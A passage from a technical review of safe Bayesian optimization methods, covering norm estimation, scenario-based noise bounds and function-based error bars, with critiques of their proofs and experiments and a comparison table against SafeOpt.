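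With confidence at least $1-\kappa$, all tests in the run are safe with probability at least $(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$. At these settings, the confidence is 99% and the probability is at least 89.1%. If $B$ is correct, SafeOpt with the same $\delta$ guarantees that all tests are safe with probability at least 99%.

The theorem covers all rounds, but its proof does not seem to justify the step from one round to all of them. In the proof, the algorithm lowers its norm estimate whenever a new one is smaller, so every round is another chance for the estimate to fall below the true norm. But the proof bounds the probability that this *ever* happens by the probability for a single fixed round. A user could repair this by dividing $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ among the planned rounds. For 20 rounds, that requires about 1,500 random functions per round, with none discarded.

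(The printed formulas contain another mismatch. The multiplier assumes a model noise variance of $\sigma$, while the posterior formulas use $\sigma^2$. With the paper's $\sigma=0.01$, the noise term in the multiplier is at least ten times too small.)

### Is the true function a typical random function?

All of this depends on the assumption that the true norm and the random norms come from the same distribution. A short calculation shows how much work the assumption does. Each random function is the sum of two parts: the smallest-norm function through its fitted values, and a remainder that is zero at every tested input. The squared norms of these parts add up:

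$$\lVert\rho\rVert_k^2 = \lVert\text{smallest-norm fit}\rVert_k^2+\lVert\text{remainder}\rVert_k^2 .$$

Apart from the simulated noise, the first term is the lower bound that the data already provide. The second term accounts for what remains unknown after the tests. It depends on where the tests were made and how the user chose to draw the coefficients, but not directly on the values the tests returned.

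With 500 terms and coefficients between −1 and 1, a random function typically has a norm of about 13 before the first test. If the user limits the coefficients to ±0.1, the typical norm is 1.3. The user no longer has to guess $B$ but still has to choose the coefficient limit, which has much the same effect. According to the paper, its settings allow norms of up to 500, but reaching 500 would require all the coefficients to be 1 and all the centres to coincide, which random draws will practically never produce.

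The true function is fixed, and nobody can sample from the distribution by which nature produced it. The random functions therefore act as a prior, and the paper acknowledges that this essentially makes the setting Bayesian. It defends the assumption by arguing that SafeOpt's $B$ also restricts the possible functions, and that a static guess of $B$ cannot improve as data come in.

In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate fell below the true norm for two functions, well within the 10% that $\gamma$ allows. But the team built these functions as random sums of kernels, the same way the algorithm builds its random functions. Fiedler and colleagues had found in their 2021 experiments that functions made this way are easy to cover with error bars. The norms were also all below 13, the typical norm of the algorithm's random functions at the start. So the test confirms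 the method where its assumption roughly holds, but gives little evidence about other functions.

In a comparison on a function with norm 5, SafeOpt tested unsafe inputs when the norm bound was guessed as 1 and missed the optimum when it was guessed as 25. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. It also stayed safe on six simulated control tasks with up to eight parameters, and for 30 iterations on a real Furuta pendulum.

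In one *PACSBO* experiment, Tokmak and colleagues limited the coefficients of the random functions to ±0.04. This made the functions too smooth, and their norms were far below the true norm of 2. The algorithm still made no unsafe test, whereas SafeOpt with a norm bound of 0.4 did. The neural network probably kept the tests safe, since the theorem no longer applied.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) uses an RKHS norm estimate to bound the error of a function fitted to 50 data points, and checks the bound on a fine grid.

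### Simulating the noise

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, from December 2025, applies the scenario approach to the noise. The noise no longer has to be sub-Gaussian. The algorithm works with any noise the user can simulate, including noise with heavy tails or a level that varies between inputs. The user must still know the norm of every function, which the algorithm uses in both the error bars and the kernel-distance steps described earlier.

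In each round the algorithm simulates a batch of noise values and takes the largest as a bound on the real noise. The paper sets the violation probability $\nu$ to 10% and $\kappa$ to 0.1%, and divides $\kappa$ among the rounds. For a single function, these settings require 71 simulated values in round 1 and 158 in round 100.

The paper states its joint guarantee of safety and optimality with confidence $1-\kappa$ and probability $1-\nu$. Besides the problem that the test count may not be finite, the safety proof has a gap. It relies on error bars that hold with probability $1-\nu$ in each round separately, which does not imply that they hold in all rounds together with probability $1-\nu$.

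Dividing $\nu$ among the rounds as well would close the gap, with moderate drawbacks. For 200 rounds, the last round would need about 36,000 simulated values, which a computer can usually generate quickly. With normal noise, the noise bound would grow by about 50%.

In one simulation with heavy-tailed noise, the new algorithm stayed safe and SafeOpt with its usual error bars did not. But those error bars were computed with an assumed noise level of 0.00001, while the actual noise scale was one fifth of the input's value. At an input of 0.5, the actual scale was 0.1, which is 10,000 times the assumed level. The violation may have been due more to this mismatch than to the heavy tails.

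### Simulating the whole function

The function-based method of Tokmak and colleagues, from April 2026, needs neither a norm bound nor a Lipschitz constant. The user chooses a set of basis functions and a probability distribution for their coefficients, and the theorem assumes that $f$ is drawn from this model.

In every round, the algorithm draws random coefficients and simulated noise many times. For each draw, it changes the coefficients as little as possible so that the resulting function passes through the readings minus the simulated noise. The error bar at each input runs from the lowest to the highest value these functions take there. An input is certified as safe if the lower end of its own error bar is above the threshold.

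With 1,000 inputs, the bars have 2,000 ends, and the standard scenario theorem requires 21,338 functions at $\nu=10\%$ and $\kappa=0.1\%$. In the paper's example, only 41 functions touched the bars anywhere. With a newer version of the theorem, which relies on counting such functions afterwards, 674 functions were enough, or 1,877 including earlier attempts in the same round. The pendulum experiment had three functions on a grid of 10,201 inputs, for which the standard theorem would have required more than 600,000.

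The model can include functions with jumps, which have no Lipschitz constant. It might suit a drone whose score drops abruptly at a crash, provided the user's distribution makes such drops likely enough in the right places.

This assumption is stronger than the one behind norm estimation, which requires only the norm of $f$ to be a typical draw. Here the whole function must be a typical draw, and it must remain so after the algorithm adjusts the random functions to the data. The paper acknowledges that this adjustment generally doesn't produce the Bayesian posterior, so even a user who chose exactly the right prior would need a further assumption.

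The safety guarantee applies to each test separately, and the paper proves no optimality guarantee. The table compares these methods with SafeOpt. All of them also need safe seeds.

| Method | What the user must know | Safety promise | Optimality promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with a valid multiplier | $B$, $L$, noise level | all tests safe with probability at least $1-\delta$ | within $\epsilon$ of the $\epsilon$-reachable maximum after $t^*$ tests |
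| LoSBO | $L$, hard limit on the noise | all tests safe with certainty | none |
| Norm estimation (2025) | a distribution whose random norms match the true norm; noise level | all tests safe with probability at least $(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$, at confidence $1-\kappa$; the proof supports this only for a single round | none |
| Scenario-based noise bounds (2025) | the norm of every function; how to simulate the noise | all tests safe with probability at least $1-\nu$, at confidence $1-\kappa$; the proof supports this only round by round | within the chosen accuracy of the reachable maximum when the algorithm stops, with no guarantee that it stops |
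| Function-based error bars (2026) | a distribution from which $f$ is a draw; how to simulate the noise | each test safe with probability at least $1-\nu$, at confidence $1-\kappa$ | none |
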